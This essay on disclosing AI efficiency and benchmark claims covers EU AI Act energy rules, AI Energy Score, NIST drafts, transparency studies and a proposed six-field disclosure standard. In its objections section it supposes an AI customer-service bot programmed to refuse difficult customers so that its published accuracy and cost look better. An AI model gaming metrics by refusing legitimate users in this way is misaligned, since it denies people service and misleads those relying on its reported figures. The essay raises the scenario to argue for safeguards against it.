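The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document each model's energy consumption. *Energy and resource efficiency*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a company that doesn't know the figure can base it on the computing resources it used. The public doesn't see the figure. Under the *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies the EU's code of practice, companies give authorities the information meant for them only when the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, requests it. Firms that build products on a model receive some information without asking, but the Act's list of what they must receive omits energy consumption.

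The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits companies that sign it to keeping this documentation up to date, but exempts some companies that lack the energy data. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the exemption contradicts the Act and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*, 2025). The European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry in February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*). She closed it in October by encouraging the Commission, which she cannot compel, to fulfil the Act's objectives (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

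The Commission may eventually go further. It asked AI developers to submit evidence by 15 May 2026 for a study of energy use, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* adds that the answers will contribute to a measurement framework and help design a possible energy and emissions label for AI. In September the Commission also proposed ratings for data centres with more than 500 kilowatts of computing capacity, and The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that the Commission expected the first labels in 2027. These ratings will cover a data centre's electricity and water, but not how much useful work its computers do.

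AI Energy Score, a voluntary scheme, comes closer to meeting ISO 14044's first two rules because it tests models on the same tasks and the same type of chip. *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings*, published by Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, describes a leaderboard of 166 models on ten tasks and a label with one to five stars. The score counts only the energy that graphics chips use. If Google's proportions applied, accelerators would account for about 58% of the energy a prompt uses, so including the other 42% could change a close ranking. Hugging Face also recalibrates the stars about every six months as the field improves, so a model can lose a star without using any more energy.

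The scheme is weakest for closed models. Their developers run the test themselves, upload the logs and promise that nobody has altered them, according to AI Energy Score's *Submission Portal*. Few developers have taken part even on those terms, and Hugging Face's *AI Models Hiding Their Energy Footprint* appealed for more to do so.

### Rules for reporting benchmark scores

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices for choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST asks evaluators to estimate uncertainty, share details of the test and qualify their claims. Researchers at Princeton University welcomed this in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), but wanted evaluators to run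 each task several times and report how much the results vary. They pointed out that a system with 90% accuracy may suit a person who checks its work but be unfit to work alone.

NIST followed with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for building tests around an organisation's own goals. In November it requested comments on a third draft document, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the current US government term for AI.) Comments close on 22 February 2027. NIST also lists the right baselines for comparing AI with non-AI alternatives as an open question, so companies don't yet have a complete official answer.

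The clearest official call for evaluators to state an objective comes from a network of government institutes in nine countries and the EU. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) tells outside evaluators to decide what a test is for before they run it, refer to that purpose in their report, and acknowledge what the test excludes. For example, if software screens job applicants, an employer afraid of missing a strong candidate needs a different measure from one that wants to filter out weak candidates. The guidance also warns that automatic grading tempts evaluators to test whatever a machine can score, which is Mintzberg's argument about measurable costs applied to AI evaluation. The advice is for evaluators and doesn't cover how to interpret the results.

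Academic conferences have more leverage, because they can refuse a paper. NeurIPS, one of the largest, requires authors to complete a checklist that covers statistical uncertainty, the computing resources for each experiment, and whether the whole project needed more computing than the published experiments did. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, so the checklist exposes some omissions without preventing them.

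*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected records of about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of these records, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test. For 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers supplied none. Some settings may exist in documents missing from the databases the paper used, but a buyer consulting those databases would face the same gaps.

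Outside checks were also rare. For 98.2% of the pairings, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information, such as training energy, the cost of building the model and whether outsiders can repeat its tests. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used.

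The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and Wan and colleagues concluded that transparency had deteriorated. But the two averages are not directly comparable. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged, made several others stricter and added companies, so part of the fall comes from a harder test. The drop from 14 to seven in the number of companies willing to submit a report is better evidence of decline. AI21 Labs also stopped publishing its training energy use, which it had disclosed in 2024.

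### A proposed standard

The standard below is a proposal, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it. Anyone who publicly claims that an AI system is better or more efficient would disclose six things:

1. The objective, including whose objective it is.
2. The measure and the functional unit.
3. The baseline, with the version, settings, tools and time limits on both sides.
4. The measurement boundary, with the main exclusions by name.
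5. The uncertainty, and how the claimant selected the result from all the versions, tests and runs it tried.
6. The people or organisations that bear the excluded costs.

A billboard has no room for all this, so the requirements grow with the space available.

| | Headline | Product page | Technical or policy report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Only if readers might assume another | One sentence | Reasons for the choice, and objectives that would reverse the result |
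| Measure and unit | Name them | Define them | Scoring rules and raw counts |
| Baseline | Name and date | Main settings on both sides | Full settings, and results against the strongest alternative |
| Boundary | Any exclusion that could reverse the claim | Main inclusions and exclusions | Itemised costs, with estimates for the exclusions |
| Uncertainty and selection | A warning if the lead is within the margin of error | Margin of error and number of tests | All results, including unfavourable ones |
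| Who bears excluded costs | Only if a large cost falls on someone other than the buyer | Name the groups | Estimate the cost to each group |

For benchmarks, Reuel and colleagues have already built software that shows the same record as a plain summary for officials and a detailed version for researchers. A claimant under the proposed standard could likewise fill in the long version once and produce the shorter ones from it.

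Only some technical and policy reports would need a review panel like ISO 14044's. A panel seems worth the delay when a report compares a product with a named rival or asks a government to spend a large sum. A researcher's claim of a modest improvement on her own earlier method can go through ordinary peer review.

### Three claims in full form

Consider three short claims: that Gemini uses 33 times less energy, that AI doubled a company's productivity, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best model for command-line work. Under the proposal, the headlines might become:

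- "Gemini's median text prompt used 33 times less electricity in May 2025 than in May 2024, by Google's own count."
- "Our developers merged 44 pull requests a month in April 2026, up from 21 in early 2025, but each reviewer now has twice as many to handle."
- "Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Artificial Analysis' tests, but behind Claude Opus 5.5 in its maker's own."

The product pages would add the following. The objectives are inferences, which is a good reason to ask claimants to state them.

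| | Gemini | Pull requests | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Less electricity per question | More software per developer | Finding the best model for command-line work |
| Measure and unit | Watt-hours per median text prompt: 0.24 | Merged pull requests per active developer per month: 44.3 | Share of attempts at 66 tasks that succeed: 67% |
| Baseline | Google's models in May 2024: about 8 | The same company in early 2025: 21.2 | Other models on the same tasks |
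| Excluded costs | Training, users' devices, outside networks | Review time, outages, later maintenance | Price, waiting time, checking |
| Uncertainty and selection | No independent check | AI's own contribution is uncertain; main estimate 46% | Margin of about 7 to 11 points |
| Who bears the excluded costs | Google, users and network operators | Reviewers and maintenance staff | The buyer |
| Missing from public information | Answer quality on the same questions; the mix of models in 2024 | Hours of review; failures traced to AI-written code | Overlap between the tasks and the training data |

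The full Gemini claim gives the dates of the comparison and lists what it excludes. Training energy can be left to the product page, because including it would probably not reverse the claim. If training had added 0.35 watt-hours to every prompt in both years, energy per prompt would have fallen about 14-fold instead of 33-fold, which is a much smaller drop but still a large one. The lack of information about answer quality is more serious, and only Google could provide it.

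The full claim about pull requests has to mention reviewers in the headline, because their extra work could cancel much of the gain. A manager at another company would also learn from the product page not to expect the tools alone to double the number of pull requests, but she couldn't calculate the return on the tools without the missing figure for review hours.

For Kimi, the margin of error comes from the usual formula for a percentage:

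margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p at 0.67, the margin is 6.5 points if all 198 attempts were independent. If the three attempts at each task always ended the same way, n would be only 66 and the margin 11.3 points. The actual margin is probably between the two. Because rival models attempt the same tasks, a direct comparison can be somewhat more precise than these margins suggest, but a gap of 0.7 points in Moonshot's figures is still no basis for choosing a model, so the buyer can compare prices instead.

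### Objections

Few people read long disclosures. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to software companies' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement. The proposed headlines are therefore short and include the facts most likely to change a reader's mind. The longer versions can still be useful with few readers, because a journalist, a competitor or a careful procurement officer can find a weak baseline and tell others.

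A company can fairly withhold some details as trade secrets, such as Google's mix of models, which might help a rival estimate its costs. But it can let a reviewer see confidential data and publish only the result, as Alphabet does with the accountants who review its environmental figures. It should also state which field it has left blank and why, because a general plea of secrecy can cover almost anything. Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access* reports that the European Commission made such a plea when a journalist requested a risk report by the social media platform X, in part to protect the platform's commercial interests. In May 2026 the Ombudswoman confirmed her finding of maladministration because the Commission had presumed the report was secret without assessing it individually, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms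 maladministration by Commission*. If a company can't reveal enough to support a broad claim, it can make a narrower one.

Small size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to disclosure. Writer and AI21 Labs are much smaller than Google and Amazon, yet both scored well above them. Small developers do have fewer people to fill in forms, and one company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a report. But the proposal applies only to those who make a claim, and its rule on selection is hardest on companies that can afford to test 27 versions of a model. A review panel would still be a real burden for a start-up that wants to compare itself with a much larger company. The start-up could avoid most of that expense by using a shared test such as AI Energy Score, provided the test measured something its customers cared about.

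Boilerplate is harder to prevent. When AI21 Labs reported its training emissions in 2024, it gave a range of 2 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. This counted as a disclosure, but the top of the range is 150 times the bottom. The company also reported using 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours, so the high figure implies roughly 400 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, as on an ordinary grid, while the low one implies almost carbon-free electricity. The range may combine results from the location-based and market-based methods, in which case labelling each result separately would have been far more informative. A standard can require numbers, units and methods, but someone still has to reject answers that meet those requirements without being informative.

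Companies will also improve whatever results they have to disclose, sometimes making undisclosed ones worse. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Less deliberate gaming can do harm too. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery so that patients could choose better hospitals and surgeons. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found in *Is More Information Better?* that hospitals responded partly by operating on healthier patients, and that sicker patients ended up worse off. The published rates were adjusted for how ill the patients were, but evidently not well enough.

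An AI company that had to publish its cost per correctly resolved query could similarly program its bot to refuse difficult customers, which would make both its accuracy and its cost look better. Listing the refusals as an exclusion, and identifying which customers are worse off, would make that strategy visible. For anything as serious as surgery, disclosure alone would be too weak, so an outsider should choose the test cases and change them often enough that the company can't prepare for them.

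### Who could enforce it

A disclosure rule can fail even when it is law. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register within a year. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that only 41% of the trials due to report results had met the deadline. The government could have fined the sponsors of the other trials but had not.

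Advertising regulators could enforce the headline level without a new law, because their existing powers cover omissions that mislead customers. They could treat the proposed fields as a guide to which omissions matter, much as the FTC uses its Green Guides. They would need staff with enough technical knowledge to distinguish, for example, a figure for the median prompt from a mean across prompts.

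Large customers are better able to enforce disclosure at the product-page level because they can refuse to buy. A health service could require all six fields from every bidder and write the promised figure into the contract. If a supplier promised $1.45 per solved query, the customer could count the returning queries for three months and get money back if the actual cost per solved query was higher. Small firms lack that bargaining power, but they would benefit if suppliers published the same page for everyone.

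Several bodies would have to enforce disclosure in technical reports. Journals and conferences can reject a paper that omits its baseline's settings. The AI Office can demand energy documentation from model developers, but it can't make a company publish a fair comparison with a rival. For government claims, the finance ministry has the most power to enforce disclosure. It could refuse to fund an AI project until the department has recorded what the service costs now, how long citizens wait and how many decisions are wrong, and withhold part of the money until the department has measured all three again.
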